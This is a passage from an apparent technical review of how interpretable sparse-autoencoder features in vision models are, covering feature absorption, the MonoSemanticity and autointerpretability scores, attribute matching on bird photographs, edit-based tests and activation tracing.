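Zhang and colleagues also re-examined absorption in Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, the feature for words beginning with "s" was inactive on 682 of them. On 306 of these, a feature for the fragment "st" was active instead, but that feature was also active on text such as "estanding", which begins with another letter. This was typical of the replacement features, and about half of the inputs that activated them didn't begin with the letter in question. The absorbing feature was therefore usually not a more specific version of the one it replaced. Similarly, in a vision model, the feature that is active in place of "dog" might represent black,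 brown and white coats, and also be active on some cats and calves. Looking for a feature specific to beagles would then not explain why "dog" was inactive.

### A fault or an efficient code?

Whether absorption is an error depends on what the SAE is supposed to recover. If the goal is to reconstruct the vector with few active features, absorption helps, because the SAE can represent a beagle with one feature instead of two without losing the information that it is a dog. Absorption can also help someone who only wants to identify breeds, since a breed too subtle to justify a separate feature may still be captured as part of a combined one.

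The answer is less clear if the SAE is supposed to recover the concepts that the vision model uses. The derivation assumes that the model represents a beagle as two separate parts, $d$ and $b$. If it does, a combined feature misrepresents the model's concepts. But if the model represents "beagle" as a single direction that happens to resemble those of other dogs, the combined feature is correct, and separate features would introduce a division that the model doesn't use. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that we can call merged features errors only after saying what the SAE should have found, which requires evidence about the model.

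Absorption is a problem for people who read the labels. Chanin and colleagues call it an interpretability illusion, because a feature can look right in every example someone checks and still have arbitrary gaps. The usual scores may not reveal these gaps. If a "dog" feature is active on every photograph of 108 breeds, but never on the other ten breeds or on anything that isn't a dog, its precision is 100%, its recall is 92% and its F1 is 96%. Most people would accept it as a dog detector.

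Absorption also changes the effect of editing a feature. If a "beagle" feature has absorbed "dog", the "dog" feature is already off for images of beagles, so setting it to zero has no effect. Setting the "beagle" feature to zero removes the information that the animal is a dog, as well as its breed. Someone who expected the model to mistake the beagle for another hound might find that it no longer recognised a dog at all.

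The most reasonable view is that absorption is an efficient code whose features have misleading names. The label "dog" would be accurate if it came with a list of exceptions. Grandien and colleagues suggest accepting less sparse SAEs to get features that behave consistently. This makes sense for using "dog" as a detector, but less so for identifying breeds, where the general feature adds little.

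Neither they nor Olson and colleagues report how often a "dog" feature is active on each breed, so we don't know how much absorption occurs among dog breeds in CLIP and DINOv2. One could easily measure this with ImageNet's labels by calculating the feature's recall separately for all 118 breeds and, where it is low, checking which features are active instead. If a "beagle" feature is active and its decoder direction contains the dog direction, absorption is the likely explanation. If no dog-related feature is active, "dog" is a poor detector. In a TopK SAE, one should also check the "dog" feature's value before the ranking step. When Zhang and colleagues did this kind of check for Gemma-2-2B, the general feature usually had a positive value on the inputs it missed, but stronger features had pushed it out of the top $K$.

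## Can a score computed without labels show that a feature stands for one breed?

Measuring a "dog" feature's recall on all 118 breeds requires a breed label for every photograph. Most image collections don't have these labels, so researchers have proposed scores that don't need them. One kind measures the similarity between images that activate a feature. Another measures how well a written explanation predicts the feature's activations. Both can reveal that a feature mixes dogs with rulers, but neither reliably distinguishes a beagle feature from one for several breeds of hound.

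### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS) in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It requires a large set of images and a second image encoder, usually DINOv2, to judge which images are alike. The calculation has four steps:

1. The second encoder turns each image $n$ into a vector $h_n$ of length 1. The similarity of two images is the cosine $s_{nm} = h_n \cdot h_m$.
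2. The feature's activations are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result $\tilde a_n$.
3. Each pair of images gets the weight $\tilde a_n \tilde a_m$, which is large only if both images activate the feature strongly.
4. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m} .$$

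Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on each of two photographs of beagles and 0.2 on a photograph of a ruler. The beagle photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler photograph. The score is $(0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67$. Without the ruler, it would be 0.9.

The 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet form about 1.25 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, avoid going through them by rewriting the score as

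$$\text{MS} = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_n \tilde a_n h_n \big\rVert^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}{\big(\sum_n \tilde a_n\big)^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2} ,$$

which gives the same result in 0.9 seconds instead of 19 minutes. In this form, it is easy to see that images with an activation of zero have no effect. A feature that is active on only five of 50 beagles can therefore score as high as one that is active on all 50. If absorption makes a "dog" feature inactive on ten breeds, its score hardly changes.

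### Scores for CLIP neurons and SAE features

The neurons in the CLIP layers that Pach and colleagues tested have an average score of about 0.0135, and their scores barely differ. The best SAE features score between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE.

This comparison exaggerates how much more monosemantic the features are than ordinary neurons. An ordinary neuron has some value on every image, so after rescaling, almost every pair of images has a substantial weight. Suppose a neuron reaches its maximum on all 50 validation beagles and is halfway up its range on every other photograph. Pairs of beagles would have less than 0.001% of the total weight, and the neuron would score about the same as one that responded to nothing in particular. Sparse features avoid this problem because they are exactly zero on most images.

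A larger dictionary raises the best score but not always the average. For Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionary sizes, trained on CLIP's final vectors, the average rose from 0.16 at an expansion factor of 1 to 0.23 at 4, then fell to 0.13 at 64. The best score rose from 0.82 to 1.00. A score of 1.00 requires practically identical images, so it is more likely to come from a feature active on a few near-duplicates than from one active on 50 varied beagles.

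The lowest scores also suggest that some features in very large dictionaries are active on only a few images. In the widest of these SAEs, the lowest score was −0.12. The squared length in the second formula can't be negative, so a feature that is equally active on $n$ images can't score below $-1/(n-1)$. Such a feature can therefore score −0.12 only if it is active on nine images or fewer.

Greater sparsity, meaning a lower $K$, raised the average score but made the reconstruction worse:

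| K | Variance explained | Average MS | Highest MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The SAE with the best average score loses more than two thirds of the variance. Breed differences may account for only a small part of a vector's length, so an SAE could get a high average score while losing many of those differences.

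Pach and colleagues also compared MS with a biological classification. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, with five nested groups of features, on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last, so narrower features tend to score higher. However, even in the last group, two top images for the same feature typically shared only an order, such as the carnivores, which include dogs, cats, bears and seals, and not a family.

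### The user study

To test whether people agree with the score, Pach and colleagues asked 1,000 questions on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each question showed the top 16 images for each of two neurons or features and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Seventy-one people took part. Each question went to three of them, and the majority answer counted.

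In the published paper, the majority chose the set with the higher MS in 82.8% of cases (79.0% in the preprint), assuming that differences between the two scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. Agreement depended strongly on the size of the difference. It was 100% when the scores differed by more than 0.8 and 56.6% when they differed by less than 0.1 (55.7% in the preprint). With 126 questions in this last group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 65%, so these answers may be no better than guessing, which would give 50%.

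The study supports using MS to find features whose top images clearly don't belong together. It didn't test whether people could name the shared concept, or whether all the images showed the same breed. People also saw only the top 16 images, while MS uses every image on which a feature is active.

### Beagles, basset hounds and rulers

Two breeds can easily differ by less than people in the study could detect. Take two photographs of beagles and two of basset hounds, and suppose that the similarity is 0.9 within a breed and 0.8 between breeds. A feature that is equally active on all four has two pairs within a breed and four between breeds, so its score is

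$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.8}{6} = 0.83 .$$

A pure beagle feature scores 0.9, only 0.07 more than the feature that mixes beagles and basset hounds. If the second pair of photographs showed rulers instead of basset hounds, with a similarity of 0.1 to the beagles, the mixed feature would score $(2 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1)/6 = 0.37$. MS therefore drops sharply when a feature mixes beagles with rulers, but barely changes when it mixes them with basset hounds.

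The difference stays small even with many breeds. If a feature is equally active on many photographs of each of $b$ breeds, its score is close to $0.8 + 0.1/b$. With all 118 breeds, the score is about 0.80, so both this general dog feature and the pure beagle feature would pass a threshold of 0.75.

Real photographs could even reverse the order. DINOv2 embeddings of beagles on sofas, on beaches and in snow may be less similar to each other than embeddings of close-ups of several hound breeds on the same kind of lawn. The beagle feature would then score lower than a feature for hounds on lawns.

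Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues added a term to the SAE's loss that rewards high MS, then compared the same feature with and without it. Without the term, the feature's top images showed polar bears and ice, but images of sports and food also activated it weakly. With the term, the feature was active mostly on polar bears and other bears, so rewarding a high score reduced the unrelated images but didn't limit the feature to one species.

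### Comparing the score with class labels

ImageNet's labels let us check what a high MS means. A feature's class purity is the share of its activating images that belong to the most common class among them. A feature that activates only on beagles has a purity of 100%, and a feature that is equally active on all 118 breeds has a purity of about 0.8%.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) reports both measures for TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet. With $K = 32$, the average MS was 0.498, but the average purity was only 22%. With $K = 128$, they fell to 0.424 and 10%. An MS of about 0.5 is therefore common among features that cover several classes. Low purity isn't necessarily a fault, since a good "dog" feature should respond to many breeds.

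The two measures rose and fell together in this comparison, where only $K$ changed. They can diverge when the SAE's design changes too. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested an L1 SAE and a BatchTopK SAE on CLIP:

| SAE | Average MS | Average class purity |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.456 | 0.2% |
| BatchTopK | 0.437 | 14.4% |

A feature with a purity of 0.2% must be active on at least 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The L1 SAE's typical feature was therefore active on at least half of the classes, yet the L1 SAE had slightly higher MS.

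### The choice of encoder

MS also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between photographs was 0.07 for DINOv3 and 0.52 for CLIP, whose vectors all point in roughly the same direction. Scores based on CLIP were consistently higher, whichever model the SAE was trained on. A CLIP-based score of 0.5 may therefore mean only that the images are about as similar as random ones.

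Pach and colleagues' results show the same shift. With an expansion factor of 4, the Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's final vectors had an average MS of 0.23 when DINOv2 judged similarity and 0.62 when a smaller CLIP model did. Ordinary neurons scored 0.01 and 0.48. If we rescale the scores so that ordinary neurons get 0 and the maximum stays 1, the SAE's averages become much closer, at 0.22 and 0.27. The size of a meaningful difference also depends on which model judges similarity. When two scores differed by 0.1 to 0.2, people agreed with the DINOv2 version 66% of the time and with the CLIP version 81% of the time.

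Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that doesn't need a second encoder. They describe each image $n$ by the set $B_n$ of SAE features that are active above their own training average. For each pair of images that activate the feature being scored, they calculate the overlap

$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

and then average it over the pairs. If a beagle and a basset hound have ten active features each and share seven, the overlap is 7/13, or 0.54.

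This avoids the bias from CLIP's geometry, but it could be misleading for breeds. If an SAE doesn't distinguish beagles from basset hounds, photographs of the two breeds activate the same features, which raises the score of a feature that mixes them. For DINOv3, the new score had a correlation with MS above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs, so it probably shares some of the weaknesses of MS.

### Scoring a written explanation

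A different approach is to write down what a feature seems to mean and test whether the description predicts its activations. Researchers first developed this autointerpretability score (AIS) for language models. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to vision in five steps:

1. Train an SAE on patch tokens, so that each feature has an activation for each part of an image.
2. Divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and have LLaVA describe each cell in words.
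3. Take the ten images that activate a feature most. Give a language model, Gemma, the captions and activations for five of them and ask what the active cells have in common.
4. Give Gemma this explanation and the captions for ten other images, five of them the remaining top images and five random. Ask it to predict the activation in every cell on a scale from 0 to 10.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the feature's AIS.

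A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are no help. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the cells, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on the captions.

They also asked people to do Gemma's task for two features of an SAE trained on bird photographs. Participants saw the images instead of captions and predicted activations as low, medium or high. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave usable explanations. Across 14 images, the correlation between Gemma's scores and the human scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be weak or strong.

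The two features responded to branches and water, which are context features that people can recognise without knowing anything about birds. The study therefore provides some evidence that AIS works for obvious concepts, but no evidence that it can distinguish a feature for one species of gull from a feature for several.

### Results for birds

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated AIS and MS for SAEs trained on CUB, the collection of 200 bird species. Each SAE had 12,288 features, and the table shows averages:

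| SAE | Features active per patch | Model | AIS | MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 50% | DINOv2 | 0.35 | 0.050 |
| L1 | 50% | ViT | 0.16 | 0.106 |
| L1 | 50% | SigLIP | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| TopK | 20% | DINOv2 | 0.16 | 0.022 |
| TopK | 20% | ViT | 0.02 | 0.058 |
| TopK | 20% | SigLIP | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | DINOv2 | 0.35 | 0.009 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | ViT | 0.28 | 0.015 |
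| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.003 |

All nine SAEs explained more than 92% of the variance, so good reconstruction didn't guarantee features that Gemma could explain. But the L1 and TopK SAEs were unusually dense. The TopK SAEs had about 2,400 active features per patch, while most of the TopK SAEs discussed so far had 20 to 256 per image. Sparser L1 and TopK SAEs may not have such low AIS.

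The AIS averages are also weak evidence about features for single species, because the procedure selects the 200 features with the highest average activation over all images. A feature active on only one of CUB's 200 species would have to activate extremely strongly to qualify. It would also have to be active in more than 320 grid cells. CUB's test set has about 29 photographs per species, each divided into 16 cells, so the feature would need to cover about 11 cells in every photograph of its species. Few birds fill that much of the picture. Features for water, branches and foliage qualify much more easily.

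### What captions leave out

Chiaburu and colleagues warn that turning image patches into captions discards visual information. They asked LLaVA to describe textures, shapes and colours, and the most common words in Gemma's explanations were generic. If a beagle's ear and a basset hound's ear are both captioned "a close-up of a dog's brown ear", Gemma can't predict different activations for them. A perfect beagle feature would then get an AIS that is too low. The researchers therefore say that a low score can't be attributed entirely to the feature.

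A high score can be misleading too. One feature got an AIS of 0.76 with the explanation that it responds to green vegetation. One of the cells given to Gemma for writing that explanation had an activation of 6 out of 10, but its caption described a blue and white sky. The feature may respond to outdoor backgrounds more generally.

The random images also make the test too easy for breeds. About 12% of ImageNet photographs show dogs, so five random ones contain no dog more than half the time. The explanation "dog" would then predict a beagle feature's activations about as well as "beagle". Using basset hounds and foxhounds instead of random images would make the test harder, but the captions would have to distinguish the breeds. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that newer vision-language models could process the images directly instead of relying on captions.

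### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared AIS and MS with five other measures across 27 combinations of SAE, model and image collection. The five measures were reconstruction quality, the share of active features, the share of feature pairs that are active together on at least one image, how far the decoder directions lie from real image vectors, and the highest similarity between any two decoder directions. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and only one of those correlations was in the direction the researchers expected. AIS and MS did not correlate with each other. The researchers conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable.

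That conclusion is reasonable, but the MS score depends on the formula used. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* prints a formula that divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of their weights, as do Chiaburu and colleagues. This greatly lowers the scores of sparse features. A perfect beagle feature, fully active on 50 of 50,000 photographs with an average similarity of 0.9, would score 0.9 if divided by the sum of the weights but 0.0000009 if divided by the number of pairs. Under the printed formula, a useless feature that was fully active on every photograph would score about 0.01, roughly 15,000 times as much as the beagle feature.

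Pach and colleagues must have used the sum of the weights for their results, as the published paper states. With the other formula, a score of 1.00 would require every image in the collection to be identical and to activate the feature fully.

The formula probably explains much of why Chiaburu and colleagues' scores are so low. Their averages range from 0.0004 to 0.106, which they contrast with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SAEs trained on whole-image vectors. For every model and image collection, the L1 SAE has the highest MS, followed by TopK and then matching pursuit, which is also their order from densest to sparsest. Training on patches alone would give no obvious reason for MS to follow the share of active features. The formula would also explain why DINOv2's ordinary neurons scored higher than SAE features in their tests, the opposite of what Pach and colleagues found for CLIP.

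The lack of correlation between AIS and MS is therefore weak evidence against the published version of MS. The correlation was also calculated from averages for whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the two scores would pick out the same features within one SAE. Recalculating MS with the sum of the weights and comparing it with AIS feature by feature would answer both questions.

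## Does a feature respond to the visual detail it is named after?

A feature named "striped belly" may respond to stripes, to bellies or to a species that has both. Scores computed without labels can't separate these cases, and Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test features against known facts about the images. Researchers can compare features with details that people have labelled, or change a single detail, in the photograph or in the feature, and see what else changes.

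### Matching features to bird attributes

CUB suits the first approach well because its photographs have labels for 312 attributes as well as for species. An attribute is a colour, shape or pattern, usually of one part of the bird, such as a cone-shaped bill or a striped breast. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on class tokens from CLIP ViT-L/14 and a small DINOv2 model, then searched for the features that best match each attribute. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, the last of which have nested dictionary sizes. Dictionaries had between 128 and 4,096 features, and every design except JumpReLU used $K = 32$.

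The simplest method matches each attribute to the single feature with the highest F1. Suppose five of ten birds have striped bellies, and feature A is active on three of them and on no other bird. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 0.75. Feature B is active on the other two striped birds and on one with a plain belly. If a bird counts as striped when either feature is active, the pair correctly labels all five striped birds and mislabels one plain bird, so F1 rises to 0.91.

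Klotz and colleagues search for such groups with a method they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), the yes-or-no version of matching pursuit described earlier. Each group usually has at most three features. After picking A, FBMP removes the birds that A covers and then picks B.

Starting with the highest F1 can lead to a worse group. Suppose feature C is active on all five striped birds and on three plain ones. Its F1 is 0.77, slightly better than A's, but it leaves no striped birds for a second feature to cover, so the search ends at 0.77. FBMP therefore picks features by a different score,

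$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}} ,$$

which gives precision more weight than recall when $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, A scores 0.88 and C scores 0.68, so the search picks A, then B, and reaches 0.91.

Removing the covered images also matters a lot. Klotz and colleagues ran the same comparison on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. For a Matryoshka SAE with 256 features, combining the ten best individual matches gave an average score of 0.08, while FBMP with the same limit gave 0.34. Both scores measure improvement over an untrained SAE of the same size.

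FBMP has a weakness when an attribute combines two concepts. Klotz and colleagues motivate FBMP with the example of a "striped belly" that an SAE has divided between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. But FBMP counts an image when *either* feature is active, so this pair would select every bird with stripes anywhere and every bird with a visible belly. Finding striped bellies would require both features to be active in the same image, which is how Zhang and colleagues combined features for the tench.

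### When the labels are wrong

Klotz and colleagues took some of the matched groups in a TopK SAE with 256 features and looked at the four photographs that most strongly activated each group. For "cone-shaped bill" and "brown upperparts", all four photographs had the right label. For "orange upperparts", three of the four had the wrong label because the orange was on the bird's underside, so the group responded to the colour but not specifically to the upperparts. For "purple underparts", none of the four birds had the attribute, probably because few birds in CUB do.

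In other cases the labels were wrong. The group for "striped breast" found birds that do have stripes, but at least one of them lacked the label. Such errors limit the score of even a perfect feature. If 100 photographs show stripes, and the labels miss 20 of them and wrongly include 20 others, a perfect stripe feature gets an F1 of 0.80.

A feature can also match a concept well because it responds to something that often appears with that concept. In COCO, the top four images for the best single "sports ball" feature were all tennis photographs, and one showed no ball. The feature probably responds to tennis in general. If nearly every sports ball in the collection is on a tennis court, counting matches can't reveal this, so Klotz and colleagues also changed the images.

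### Changing one detail in a photograph

They built a collection of image pairs called synCUB. The two images in each pair are meant to differ in only one respect, such as whether the bird's breast is solid or spotted. They gave an image-editing model, Flux2, a photograph to edit and a second photograph that showed the desired attribute, and told it to change only that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background.

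Flux2 produced 3,063 pairs, covering 43 attributes and 33 bird species. A classifier flagged 54% of them as possibly wrong. Klotz and colleagues checked the flagged pairs by hand and removed 130, leaving 2,933. They did not check every pair that the classifier had passed. In a later review, without knowing which pairs had been flagged, they rejected 10.7% of 150 passed pairs and 20.7% of flagged pairs. About one in ten of the unchecked pairs is therefore probably faulty. The original review had removed only about 8% of flagged pairs, so people don't always agree on what counts as a clean edit.

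The test begins with the features that FBMP matched on ordinary CUB photographs. For each pair, it records whether any feature in the group for the new attribute switches on, and whether the group for the old attribute switches off. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the change in the share of images that activate the group for the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the same for the removed attribute. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) is

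$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

Suppose Flux2 turns solid breasts into spotted ones in 100 photographs, with these results:

| Group of features | Active on originals | Active on edited images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to "spotted breast" | 20 | 70 | +0.50 |
| Matched to "solid breast" | 80 | 50 | −0.30 |

The score is $0.50 - (-0.30) = 0.80$, out of a maximum of 2. If the "spotted breast" group responded to the marshes where spotted birds live rather than to the spots, it would be active on the same photographs before and after the edit, so its change would be 0 however well it matched the labels.

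The score ignores how strongly a feature is active, so a fall in activation from 5 to 0.1 counts as no change, while a fall from 0.1 to 0 counts as a complete change. Klotz and colleagues chose this because they don't want to reward a feature that represents different concepts at different strengths. They also tried a matching method that uses activation strength. On CUB, it did barely better than an untrained SAE, and its groups responded less well to the edits.

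Klotz and colleagues also checked whether the edits affected features for attributes that should have stayed the same. On average, the group of features for an unchanged attribute switched on or off in 21% of cases on synCUB and in 12% on the corresponding COCO collection, where Flux2 removes an object from the scene. They consider these rates low, but 21% is a substantial side effect for fine details. Faulty edits and shared features may each cause some of it. If the groups for "yellow throat" and "yellow crown" both contain a general feature for yellow, an edit that turns the throat yellow can activate both.

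### Results by design and dictionary size

A larger dictionary didn't reliably give better features for bird attributes. The table shows how the results changed with dictionary size when FBMP could use up to three features per attribute. Matching scores are again relative to an untrained SAE.

| Design | Model | Match with labels | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | CLIP | Best at 512 features, then falls | Follows the match |
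| Matryoshka | CLIP | Best at 256, then falls | Follows the match |
| TopK | CLIP | Rises until 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| JumpReLU | CLIP | Rises from 256 to 4,096 | Roughly constant |
| BatchTopK | DINOv2 | Best at 512, then falls | Roughly constant |
| Matryoshka | DINOv2 | Best at 256, drops at 512, partly recovers | Best in the largest dictionaries |
| TopK | DINOv2 | Rises until 2,048 | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls |
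| JumpReLU | DINOv2 | Rises until 4,096 | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls moderately |

TopK on CLIP is the clearest example of why relying on labels alone is risky. As its dictionary grew, its features matched the attributes better but responded less and less to changes in them.

Features that each respond to a single species could produce this result. Suppose a large TopK dictionary has one feature for each of three species with spotted breasts. As a group, the three features match the label "spotted breast" well. If Flux2 paints spots on a bird of a fourth species, the three features may not activate, because the rest of the bird still looks like the fourth species. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could by counting how many species activate each feature in a group.

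They recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the evidence for this is mixed. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, which is few for an SAE with 4,096 features. In BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on CUB, larger dictionaries had higher reconstruction error on new photographs, a sign of overfitting. The larger dictionaries' poorer matches may therefore reflect the small training set rather than a general problem with large dictionaries. Overfitting doesn't explain everything, though, because on COCO the largest BatchTopK and TopK dictionaries for CLIP responded less well to edits than medium-sized ones, even though reconstruction kept improving with size. It is unclear whether the advice applies to dictionaries of 16,000 or more features trained on all of ImageNet.

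Sparsity had a similar optimum. With 1,024 features on CLIP, the match with CUB attributes was best when 16 or 32 features were active per image and fell sharply when more were active.

Every SAE did much worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the attribute labels. The probes used the same vectors as the SAEs, so the vectors contain information about bird attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in individual features or small groups of features. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) argues that SAEs and models trained on labelled concepts have the same basic form, because both learn directions and combine them with positive weights. If so, the gap comes mainly from which directions an SAE learns without labels. Part of the gap may also come from the comparison, since training fits a probe's cut-off to the attribute,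 while a feature counts as active at any value above zero.

### Comparison with untrained SAEs

An SAE that has learned nothing should score low on a measure of interpretability. Klotz and colleagues therefore calculated several measures for trained SAEs, a TopK SAE with random weights, and random activations.

TAPAScore fell to nearly zero in both random conditions, on bird photographs and everyday scenes. The match with labels also fell clearly, but chance matches kept it above zero. The MonoSemanticity score, averaged over all features, barely changed. On CUB, a measure based on training a predictor to relate features to attributes also barely changed.

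A fifth measure, of how well the SAE preserves which images are neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Random weights can keep similar images close together without separating any concepts, so this measure is not evidence that features have meaningful names.

The comparison supports using TAPAScore to test a whole SAE, but not to validate the names of individual features, because the score averages over many attributes. An SAE with excellent colour features and useless pattern features could still score fairly well.

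### Tracing what causes an activation

Edited photographs exist for only 43 bird attributes. For any other feature, researchers usually highlight the patches where it is most active, which can be misleading because attention brings information into those patches from elsewhere in the image. Han and colleagues instead estimate which parts of the image cause the activation. They work backwards from one activation of a feature through the SAE and each layer of the model, dividing the activation among the patches that contributed to it.

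One CLIP feature, called "despair", was most active on a patch of empty floor. The method traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Someone looking only at the highlighted patch would have had no reason to think of the pills or the face.

To check the method, Han and colleagues insert patches of the original image into a blank one, one at a time, beginning with those the method ranks as most important. If the ranking is right, the feature's activation should recover quickly. It recovered considerably faster with their ranking than when they inserted the most active patches first. Their ranking did modestly better even for features that are active in the expected place.

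They also inspected the first 100 features at each layer and counted those whose most active patches were far from the patches that caused the activation. They found few before layer 9 and about 14% at layer 22 of 24. People could reasonably disagree about how to classify some of these features, and 100 features per layer is a small sample. Still, many vision SAEs use layers near the end of the model, where the problem was most common.

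For birds, this method can show whether a "spotted breast" feature depends on the breast or on the reeds behind it. It can't show which property of the breast matters, because the spots, their density and the colour between them are all in the same patches.

### Decoding a changed feature into an image

Gu and colleagues address this problem by changing a feature and turning the result back into a picture. Two features may be active on the same feathers, but if raising one adds spots and raising the other darkens the background colour, they represent different properties.

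The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on patch tokens from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. For a patch with vector $h_p$, they multiply the feature's activation $z_{p,k}$ by a factor $\gamma$:

$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is the feature's decoder direction. If the activation is 5, a factor of 0 removes $5w_k$ and a factor of 4 adds $15w_k$. As in the edits by Cunningham and colleagues, whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the vector. The change applies only to the patches that account for 80% of the feature's total activation in the image, with a minimum of four patches.

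The changed vectors pass through the model's last layer and into a decoder that rebuilds a whole image from patch vectors. Comparing the images for low and high values of $\gamma$ then shows what the feature adds. Daujotas's previews also showed this, but they started from a template, and most of the picture's content came from Kandinsky. This method starts from a particular photograph, so small differences are easier to attribute to the feature.

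Judging by its top images, one feature seemed to respond to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to a bird in flight. Raising the feature turned the tail whiter and left the rest of the bird much the same. In the examples that Gu and colleagues show, the effects were also similar across photographs. For instance, raising one SigLIP 2 feature produced more green plants in each of three pictures.

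### Do the decoded images help to predict activations?

To measure this, Gu and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, some evidence about a feature and two new photographs. The model had to pick the photograph that activates the feature more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The two photographs were more similar overall than 99% of random pairs, but one activated the feature strongly and the other activated it less than 15% as strongly.

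Each combination of model and image collection had 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs. The table gives the accuracy for DINOv3. NABirds is a larger collection of bird photographs, and Cars contains similar car models.

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
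| High images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| High and low images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| High and low images and reconstructions | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The 59.0% for descriptions on CUB is low. If GPT-5.6-Terra either identified the answer or guessed, it identified the answer for only 18% of pairs, compared with 43% when it was given all the images. A short name for a bird feature is therefore little help in predicting which of two similar birds will activate it.

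The features themselves may still be clear. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that, for language models, such tests mix the quality of an explanation with the interpretability of the feature. The results for birds show the same thing. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the descriptions from the high-activation images, yet did better when it saw those images directly. In a smaller test on NABirds with all three kinds of image, accuracy was 72.9% from the images and 67.1% from a sentence based on them. Some features may represent a consistent visual property that is hard to describe in one sentence.

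Images with low activation helped much more than reconstructions did. On CUB, adding them to the high-activation images raised accuracy by 6.0 points, or 300 of the 5,000 pairs. Adding reconstructions as well raised it by another 1.1 points, or 55 pairs. Reconstructions gave a small additional gain in seven of the eight combinations of model and collection. Photographs that don't activate a feature are therefore the better starting point for checking its name, and they are very easy to find.

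The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where reconstructions lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%. Without the low images, they lowered it more, from 74.7% to 71.4%. With SigLIP 2, reconstructions raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.5% to 73.9%. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's categories are coarser, which makes the right photograph easier to pick. This explains why reconstructions had less to add, but not why they lowered accuracy with DINOv3. Perhaps some of the decoded images led GPT-5.6-Terra to the wrong property.

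The benchmark left out features that were active mainly on the background, so it doesn't show whether the method would detect that a feature named after a dog breed responds to a leash or a lawn.

Gu and colleagues also checked two common scores for written descriptions. One uses CLIP to compare the description with the regions where the feature is active. The other measures how much those regions overlap with the described object, as marked by a second model. Across four kinds of evidence on NABirds, the CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 and the overlap between 0.232 and 0.248, although accuracy differed considerably. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, also criticise CLIP similarity as a measure of a description's faithfulness.

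### Errors from the image decoder

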